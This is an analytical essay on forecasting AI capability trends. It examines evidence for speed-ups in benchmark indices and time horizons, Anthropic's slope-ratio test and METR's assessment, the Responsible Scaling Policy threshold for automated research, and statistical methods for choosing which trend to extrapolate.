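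For a forecaster, the seven-point jump is a one-off gain, while extra growth from reinforcement learning continues for as long as developers can scale up that training.

### A distortion shared by the measures

Agreement between the three measures would be more convincing if they were independent. All three score largely the same frontier models, rely mostly on tasks that a program can grade, and use an S-shaped curve to convert results into ability or time. A shared distortion of the kind Lewis suspects could therefore produce a break in all three even if the pace of progress had not changed.

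One form of this objection is that the index is compressed at lower scores, so that a large improvement there earns few points. The frontier would then seem to speed up once it left the compressed range, at around 127 points. Developers further behind should also have seemed slow in that range, but they didn't. Meta's best model rose from 109.7 in February 2023 to 129.0 in July 2024, nearly 14 points a year. Catching up is easier than leading, so this doesn't show that the scale is even, but it does make compression an unlikely explanation for the frontier's flat year. GPT-4's unusually large lead is a better explanation.

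The jumps in the earlier table are also evidence against a distortion that depends on the score. They started from scores between 129 and 136 and came after models adopted reasoning. Models without reasoning passed through much of the same range in smaller steps. GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning, reached 137.6 in February 2025, one point above o1-mini, which had come out more than five months earlier.

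Lewis's remaining suspicion is that the new reasoning benchmarks of 2024 changed what the index tests. If those benchmarks test exactly the skills that the new training improves, the jump is real on those tasks but exaggerates the gain in everything else. The ECI cannot be used to check this, because its scores depend on the disputed benchmarks.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers can therefore apply reinforcement learning most easily. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Scores also differ between mathematics and programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a mathematics version of the index but only 164 on a software version, where Claude Fable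 5.1 scores 167. At 14 points a year, Astra's six-point gap amounts to about five months of progress. A single index can't show whether progress in both fields sped up at the same time.

### Rescoring the index in November 2026

Epoch AI fitted all these trends before it changed how it calculates the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which is meant to give better-justified margins of error and direct comparisons between models. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average.

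A change of that size is very unlikely to remove the break. If the early slope of 8.3 points a year had continued from April 2024, the trend would have been 11.5 points below the later line by November 2025. Ordinary updates had also moved scores by similar amounts. Between the data sets Epoch AI used in December 2025 and September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 0.9 points and GPT-4's rose by 0.4, but the faster trend remained.

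The estimated date and slope ratio could change more. The one-point average does not cover models weaker than GPT-4, whose scores largely determine how strong the evidence for the break looks. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a possible source of error in the newest scores. On an S-shaped curve, a score of exactly 100% would require infinite capability, so the analyst must replace it with a slightly lower score. Replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty on the underlying scale (before allowing for the benchmark's slope), while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Perfect scores are most common among the newest models, so this choice would affect the later slope more than whether the earlier bend appears.

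### Evidence from the workplace

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five, estimated from ECI scores with those based on figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. For the same models, the horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

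Naam's comparison shows an even larger gap for the best model available on 1 September 2026. The conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Part of that gap comes from the conversion. METR's best measured horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon must be shorter. On the moderately steep example curve from the first section, it would be about a quarter as long, or just under seven hours, which is still about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

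The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. Naam's figures for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). Udinmwen's summary, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If the 46% and the 12 minutes describe similar work, METR's formula puts the 50% horizon at about two hours, roughly a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. This gap is much smaller than the one at 80%. Success in the workplace seems to fall only gradually as tasks get longer, perhaps because agents can fail real tasks of any length for reasons that benchmarks exclude.

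Naam took the Google figures from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Because two companies report similar results, the pattern is less likely to come from a quirk in OpenAI's records, though the companies may use different tasks and judge success differently. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a consistent result from a smaller test. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work.

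None of this contradicts a break in 2024, because a workplace horizon that is always one thirty-fourth of the benchmark horizon has the same doubling time. Naam's evidence on growth is more relevant. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends predicted. But four months is a very short window, and employees may change what they delegate. OpenAI reported in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If people delegate harder work as agents improve, success at a given task length rises more slowly than ability does.

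According to the same post, research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these measures, because it has many other bottlenecks. Naam therefore has good reason to object to forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can reliably take over. To test for the 2024 break itself, analysts would need success rates on comparable workplace tasks from before and after that year, but Naam's comparison of growth begins in June 2026.

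## Judging a speed-up from the newest few models

The 2024 break can be checked against more than two years of later models. The further speed-up reported in 2026 is much harder to judge, because when Anthropic first described it in April, only one model was clearly above the old trend. A single high score could be luck, a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. The newest scores are also the least certain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the strongest models well. Analysts also tend to test for a break just after a model has impressed them, when its score is most likely to include some luck.

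### Monitoring one model at a time

Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, pointed out that if an analyst reruns an ordinary test after every new data point and never stops, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100%. They proposed starting from a period known to have no break and comparing later data with a limit that rises over time. The limit is high enough to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at about 5%.

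One of their two procedures uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The analyst measures how far each new model lands from the old trend, in standard deviations, and adds up these deviations. Random deviations mostly cancel out, but if growth has sped up, each new model lands further above the old line than the last and the sum rises quickly. For independent, normally distributed errors and an old trend known exactly, a simple limit of this type raises an alarm after n new models when

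|sum of deviations| > √((n + 1)(6.0 + ln(n + 1))).

The table applies it to the speed-up used earlier, in which the doubling time falls from seven months to four, with one new model a quarter and noise of 0.5 doublings.

| New models | Expected sum of deviations | Ordinary 5% limit | Monitoring limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
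| 5 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

On average, the sum passes the ordinary limit at the third model and the monitoring limit at the fourth, so protecting against repeated testing delays detection by about three months here. The protection is a greater disadvantage when there is only one new model, which must be 3.7 standard deviations from the trend instead of 2.0.

The old trend is an estimate, so Chu, Stinchcombe and White compared each new point with a forecast from all the points before it and divided the gap by the forecast's standard error. Refitting the trend after each new point pulls it towards the new data, so a real change takes longer to show up. The method also assumes the starting period has no break, and the AI record has at least one.

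### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test of whether the company's models were improving faster. The test uses the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

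Anthropic used only its own models, and only those that beat all its earlier ones. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted a line on each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 means the models improve as much in one year as they used to in two.

Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest and highest ratios came from these slopes, in AECI points a year:

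| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | Mythos Preview |

The highest ratio depends on one later model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6, and the slope of 67.4 points a year between them comes from a gain of about 11 points. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9. Small errors in the scores would also change the ratio substantially. If each of the two scores had a standard error of two points, the slope between them would have a standard error of 17 points a year, which is more than the earlier slope itself.

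Anthropic's published margins of error are probably too narrow because they come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Leaving out a fifth of the data each time captures only about half of the true standard error, as in the LessWrong search for the 2024 break.

Using the ratio also assumes that the gain reflects faster growth, but it might be a level shift, meaning a one-time jump. Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through the earlier models. A year after Opus 4.6, the frontier would still be 5.8 points above that line if the gain was a one-time jump, but about 35 points above it if the slope changed starting with Opus 4.6.

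It is better to test whether a single new model falls outside the old trend's prediction interval, as in the predictive Chow test. The Opus 4.7 card fitted its line to eight earlier models. If these were roughly evenly spaced, a gap of 5.8 points is significant at the 5% level when the models' typical scatter around the line is below about 1.9 points. To exceed the monitoring limit in the table above, the scatter would have to be below about 1.3 points.

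Anthropic checked whether the slope ratio held when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This second check is particularly useful because it shows how often the test would have raised a false alarm in the past. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend depended significantly on the data and method. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty and did not know whether the faster growth would continue.

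### Why Anthropic did not credit AI with the bend

A bend in the trend does not show what caused it. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews with Anthropic that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the research were sensitive.

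It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic also argued that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and that Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors. This is a good reason not to use the bend to judge what Mythos Preview can do for research, but it doesn't rule out that earlier models contributed to the bend.

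The last argument compared staff productivity with the overall pace of progress. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic estimated that the overall pace had less than doubled. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

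The fourfold figure may be too high. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true gain at closer to 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. In that review, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

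### Claude Opus 4.7 and the models after it

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. It scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, which rose 13.6 points a year. If progress had sped up across all of Anthropic's models, one might have expected a higher score.

Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence against a speed-up than it looks. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally only since 24 February, about seven weeks before it announced Opus 4.7, so it had little time to use the stronger model to develop the weaker one. Todd also infers from Mythos Preview's price that it may be about five times larger than Opus 4.7, so growth could continue at the old rate among Opus models even while the company's best models pull ahead. Analysts faced the same problem with training compute after 2015, when they had to decide whether they were looking at one trend or two groups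 of models.

The slope ratio leaves out Opus 4.7 because that model did not beat Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7's score therefore cannot offset a lucky score for Mythos Preview. On average, the two models scored 3.4 points above the old trend line.

Todd thought the most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview's score were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase brings future gains forward, but a developer cannot repeat it every few months. Anthropic's models had also trailed the leaders on the public index, so part of the gain may have been Anthropic catching up. Outside analysts who converted the AECI score to the public scale found that Mythos Preview was roughly on the trend for all developers.

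Later releases made it less likely that the speed-up was a fluke. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a later system card for a model in Anthropic's Haiku line put the speed-up at about 1.7 times. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about late September, put it at 1.5 times or more.

A level shift could still produce ratios of this size. Suppose growth continues at 13.6 points a year, but the series jumps by 5.8 points halfway through the latest year. A line fitted to that year alone, with models spread evenly over it, has a slope of 22.3 points a year, or 1.6 times the old rate. To rule this out, an analyst needs to see growth continue after the jump. According to Mowshowitz, an analyst could still argue for a single step at Mythos Preview from the public models alone, but not after including the stronger models Anthropic had kept internal.

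### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to those internal models' scores. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

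METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It published these estimates from AECI scores:

| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for growth since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
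| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The slope probably did rise, because the confidence interval excludes 1 and every analysis choice gave a ratio above 1. The size of the rise is much less certain. A true ratio of 1.1 would be hard to notice, while a ratio of 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

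Readers cannot check most of the case for the headline figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say which depended on redacted material.

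The redactions do not make the conclusion wrong, and METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An outside forecaster can inspect the AECI trend, but therefore has to treat the overall conclusion partly as expert judgement.

### The policy threshold

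The size and cause of the speed-up matter for Anthropic's safety commitments. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
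- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continued progress would probably speed it up further.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one. If compute and algorithms together used to improve ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold a year, because two ninefold gains multiply. On a log scale, this is a slope ratio of 2.

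Once the company crosses the threshold, its plan calls for measures such as ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work and using AI to check those logs for threats. It also calls for regular alignment assessments and for risk reports with outside review.

A forecaster has to ask separately whether the slope changed, by how much, and why. The slope could have risen by half because of AI, or doubled because of a large increase in compute, and neither would be a doubling caused by AI. The evidence can be strong on one question and weak on the others. In April, for example, Anthropic accepted that the slope of its trend had changed, could not say by how much, and was confident that AI was not the cause.

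### Choosing the baseline era

The slope ratio depends as much on the earlier rate as on the current one. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year until March 2024, 15 a year until September 2025 and 28 a year after that. In October 2026, analysts who agree on every score can still report very different speed-ups if they compare the current rate with different earlier rates.

| Baseline | Average growth (points a year) | Slope ratio for growth of 28 |
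|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to March 2024 | 8 | 3.5 |
| January 2022 to September 2025 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| April 2024 to September 2025 | 15 | 1.9 |
| April 2024 to March 2026 | 18.3 | 1.5 |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 28 | 1.0 |

METR's baseline begins in March 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in the public index a month later, in April, so METR's baseline mostly covers a period when progress was already fast. A baseline starting in 2022 would probably give a larger ratio, but it would count the 2024 speed-up again.

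Descriptions of METR's result often changed the baseline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but a year earlier was November 2025, when the faster growth had already begun by METR's dating. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gave the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, although METR's is 19 months long. The shorter baseline gives about the same ratio with a wider margin of error if growth was steady from March 2024 to October 2025, and a smaller ratio if growth was already speeding up during those months.

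Another problem is that the policy uses the fastest earlier rate, and the fastest of several noisy rates is usually an overestimate. Suppose true growth is a steady 14 points a year, models appear quarterly and scores scatter by two points around the trend. The fastest of three separate three-model stretches will average about 19 points a year. Doubling that gives a threshold of 38, which is 2.7 times the true earlier rate. A longer baseline such as METR's reduces this bias. The effect also depends on what counts as a model generation, since three minor releases can span only a few months.

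An analyst also has to decide when AI began to contribute significantly to research. If AI already helped a great deal in mid-2025, including those months in the baseline raises it and hides part of the effect the threshold is meant to detect.

### Observed and expected acceleration

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. That could still meet the policy's conditions, because only the total pace has to double, with AI a plausible cause of a substantial part of the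 increase.

A second way to estimate AI's contribution starts from researchers' productivity. Cotra reasons that progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra puts the required increase at very roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times from the newest internal models.

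Anthropic's estimate in April implied that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain. If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, the twelvefold gain reported in the survey would multiply progress by about 1.6 on Anthropic's estimate, which is below the doubling threshold, and by about 2.1 on Cotra's, which is just above it. Neither figure allows for staff overrating their own gains.

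Anthropic's statements moved towards the threshold over the autumn. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in the public version of its August risk report, described AI as speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

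In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, argued on 6 November that Anthropic already had. Some forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment.

The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, which makes sense because observation is slow. Suppose the old rate is 14 points a year and an analyst wants to distinguish a slope ratio of 2 from one of 1.5. With one frontier model a quarter and scatter of two points, the analyst needs five models, spanning a year, for about an 80% chance of telling them apart. By then, a company on the faster path would have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Acting on an expectation avoids this delay, but it also allows the company to declare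 the threshold crossed before the slope has doubled, so the declaration would not be evidence that the slope has doubled.

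## Choosing which trend to extrapolate

Forecasters often have to give a number before there is enough data to show whether a recent speed-up is real. A significance test is not enough to decide which trend to extend, because a real break can still be too small or too recent to be worth modelling.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a break has certainly happened. The usual advice is to discard everything before it, but Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this often makes forecasts worse. In a linear regression, the expected squared error of the next forecast is

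σ² × (1 + B + E),

where σ² is the variance of the noise after the break, B is the squared bias from including old data, and E is the error from estimating the line with a limited number of points. Starting the window earlier raises B. It also lowers E, provided the old data were no noisier than the new.

The best window therefore includes more old data when the break is small, when few data points follow it, and when the data are noisier after it. AI capability series often meet the last two conditions because there are few new models and their scores are the least certain.

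The next table shows the trade-off for a time-horizon forecast one year beyond the newest model. The old doubling time is known to be seven months, and new models appear quarterly with independent errors of 0.5 doublings. Each forecast starts from the average level of the new models and extrapolates with the old slope, the slope fitted to the new models alone, or the midpoint of the two. The last three columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error in doublings.

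| True new doubling time | New models | Old slope | New slope | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| 4 months | 4 | 1.79 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 4 months | 6 | 2.10 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 4 months | 8 | 2.42 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| 5.5 months | 3 | 0.65 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| 5.5 months | 4 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 5.5 months | 6 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 5.5 months | 8 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

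When growth has sped up by 75%, the old slope still forecasts slightly better than the new one with three new models, but the new slope is better with four. When the speed-up is mild, the new slope is better only after six. The midpoint of the two slopes is never the worst of the three, which matters because the forecaster does not know which half of the table applies.

Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window with at least two to three times as many data points as unknown parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so its window should include at least four to six AI models.

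### When a break is worth modelling

In the table, fitting a new slope improves the forecast once the true change in slope is larger than the standard error of the new estimate. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, built a test on the same principle. It checks whether the change is large enough for the post-break data alone to give a better forecast than the whole sample, whereas an ordinary break test checks only whether the change is zero.

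Testing whether a break is important enough to affect forecasts is stricter than testing whether it exists. For a break date known in advance, the 5% critical value rises from 3.84 to 7.00, so the estimated change has to be 2.65 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. In a large set of US economic and financial series, Boot and Pick found that breaks important enough to affect forecasts were two to three times rarer than the standard sup-Wald test (a relative of the sup-F test) indicated. Modelling only those breaks made the forecasts substantially more accurate on average.

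The bend in METR's TH1 data passes this test if we treat the break date as known. The F statistic is about 21 with announcement dates and 10 with version dates, both above the threshold of 7.00. The threshold is higher if the break date was found by searching the data, so the result with version dates is doubtful in that case.

Economists usually forecast one or a few quarters ahead, while AI forecasters often look several years ahead. The bias from ignoring a slope change and the error from estimating one both grow roughly in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks, so their ratio stays about the same. A longer horizon therefore doesn't make a doubtful slope more reliable, but it does increase the forecast error from choosing the wrong one.

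Another approach is to let the forecast adapt without deciding whether a break has occurred. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have long argued that level shifts are a major cause of forecast failure, because a model fitted to the old level keeps predicting a return to it and so keeps erring in the same direction. One remedy is an intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. For a trend line, this means keeping the slope but starting from the newest point. A more radical remedy is to project the latest change forward and ignore the older record. This responds quickly to a new slope, but it also extrapolates any noise in the last two points.

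*SynForecast* (2026) tested how forecasting methods that use different amounts of history handle a level shift. The test used artificial monthly series of 144 observations, in versions identical up to the shift. A neural network that used only the last 18 observations was almost unaffected by earlier shifts but did badly when the shift fell within those 18. An automatic exponential-smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost only a little accuracy if the shift was at least six observations old. The experiment did not include slope changes, which are harder to absorb because the gap between the old and new trends keeps widening.

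No method forecasts best in every case. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared models of structural breaks on 60 economic series. Modelling the break process was often important for a good forecast, but in many other cases a simple rolling window did well.

### Procedures for using the old data

A forecaster who suspects a break has four basic options.

1. Fit one line to the full sample.
2. Fit a line only to the points after the estimated break.
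3. Fit one line to everything but give older points less weight. Weighted least squares minimises Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − a − b tᵢ)², with wᵢ = 2^(−age/H), where H is the age at which a point counts half as much as the newest.
4. Estimate the probability p that the break is real and average the forecasts on the log scale: p × post-break forecast + (1 − p) × full-sample forecast.

Pesaran and Timmermann also average forecasts from windows with many different starting dates, which avoids estimating the break date. The weights can be equal or favour windows that predicted past data well. Pesaran and Timmermann expect averaging to work better than picking one window when breaks are small. Choosing a single window by its past errors may work well when the break is large and clear, but it requires holding back recent points to measure those errors, which is difficult because an AI series has few points.

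Here are the results for the invented ten-point series from the earlier sections, whose latest value is 12.8 doublings.

| Procedure | Forecast growth over the next year, in doublings |
|---|---|
| Full sample | 1.9 |
| Full-sample slope, starting from the newest point | 2.8 |
| Weights that halve with each year of age | 3.0 |
| Equal average over seven starting points, at least four points each | 3.1 |
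| Average with a 75% probability of a break | 3.5 |
| Post-break points only | 4.0 |

The lowest and highest forecasts differ by a factor of more than four after one year. Nearly half of that gap comes from the forecasts' starting levels rather than their slopes. The full-sample line passes 0.9 doublings below the newest point, so extrapolating it means assuming that the series will fall back to the line. Starting from the newest point removes that assumption but carries any luck in the newest score into the forecast. The evidence for a break in this series is strong enough to justify using the post-break line or something close to it.

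### A worked example from Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026, the best measured model was Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025 with a time horizon of 320 minutes. The table extends that score by a year, using METR's doubling times from the same month and the formula

320 minutes × 2^(365/doubling time in days).

| Window | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Time horizon in November 2026 |
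|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 92 hours |

A forecaster unsure whether to use the longest or shortest window could average the two forecasts, 19 and 92 hours. Averaging on the log scale is appropriate because the trends are straight lines there. Equal weights give the geometric mean, 42 hours. A 25% weight on the faster trend gives 29 hours, and a 75% weight gives 62. Averaging the hours directly with equal weights would give 55, because the faster trend contributes most of the sum.

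The starting point is almost as uncertain as the slope. Opus 4.5's wide interval alone spreads the slow forecast from 10 to 44 hours and the fast one from 49 to 209 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes time horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve would also lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

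The best result Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 was 27 hours. The slow trend was about half a doubling too low, the 131-day trend was 0.4 doublings too high, and the even-odds average was 0.6 too high. The 89-day trend was 1.7 doublings too high, or more than three times the reported result. The shortest window was by far the worst choice for this forecast, even though growth had sped up.

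The comparison is rough because the task suite changed. If TH1.1 would have given a score 55% higher than TH2, the same size of difference as GPT-5 showed at the previous revision, the November result is equivalent to 42 hours, exactly the even-odds average. The 89-day trend would hold only if the TH1.1 score were more than three times the TH2 score.

### When the two errors have different costs

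The best forecast is not always the best basis for a plan. An organisation that tests AI systems, for example, has to build tasks long before it knows how capable the models will be. If it prepares for 90-hour time horizons and models reach only 20 hours, the tasks it built too early will still be useful later. But it won't be able to measure the best models if it prepares for only 20 hours and they reach 90.

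Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing a speed-up, and p the probability that the faster trend is right. Preparing for the faster trend has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, it is better to prepare for the faster trend when its probability is above 20%. At a probability of 25%, the expected loss is 0.75F from preparing and 1.00F from not preparing, where F is the loss from a false alarm. Preparing is therefore the better choice even though the slower trend is three times as likely.

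Many plans can be scaled up or down, and the same costs then determine how far to go. If costs rise in proportion to the size of the error, the best planning figure is the M/(F + M) quantile of the forecast, here the 80th percentile. Suppose the 19-hour forecast has a probability of 75% and the 92-hour one 25%, each with a standard error of one doubling. The combined distribution has a median of 26 hours, which the organisation should use as its forecast, and an 80th percentile of 66 hours, which it should plan for. The chance of exceeding 100 hours is 12%.

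These losses should affect the plan, not the probability. An analyst who raises p because a miss would be disastrous counts that loss twice, and readers who face different losses can no longer use the forecast. A company deciding whether to borrow for a data centre might lose far more from a false alarm than from a miss, so F/(F + M) could be 80%.

Acting at a 20% threshold also means that up to four in five alarms will be false. Each false alarm may do little harm, but an organisation that keeps raising them could lose the trust it needs when an alarm is real, and F should include that loss.

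Waiting for another model makes sense only if the delay does little harm. In spring 2026, Todd thought that continuing the existing trend would probably lead in three to four years to something like artificial general intelligence and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If progress accelerated, both could arrive in one to two years. Someone whose preparations take two years could not wait a year for a clearer trend and still be ready in the faster case.

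### The record of missed speed-ups

Since early 2025, AI forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it, though the record is less one-sided than it first looks.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. Of the suite's 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four in all six attempts.

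In the March post, Cotra worked out what other doubling times would have implied.

| Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026, from five hours in January |
|---|---|
| 212 days | 16 hours |
| 118 days | 43 hours |
| About 3.5 months (2025 only) | 54 hours |

Cotra concluded that using only the previous year's trend would probably have worked better. The November data make that less clear. If the record doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours on 20 November, it will reach about 35 hours by the end of December. The original forecast of 24 hours would then be about half a doubling too low, 54 hours slightly more than half a doubling too high, and 100 hours one and a half doublings too high. The change of task suite makes this comparison uncertain, but on METR's measure the revision looks further off than the original forecast.

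*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) shows the underestimates more clearly. It scores 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting), AI experts, company leaders and Todd. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Todd predicted 32% on the benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most predictions, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that.

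Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast halfway between it and the earlier, slower trend. Progress then followed the faster one. Averaging two trends limits the error if either fails, but guarantees an error if one of them holds. That error isn't evidence that averaging was unreasonable at the time. Todd also made the separate mistake of treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, though both are doublings.

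The largest surprise came from a model that explicitly included acceleration, which the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, uses to forecast when AI will automate AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's November assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%.

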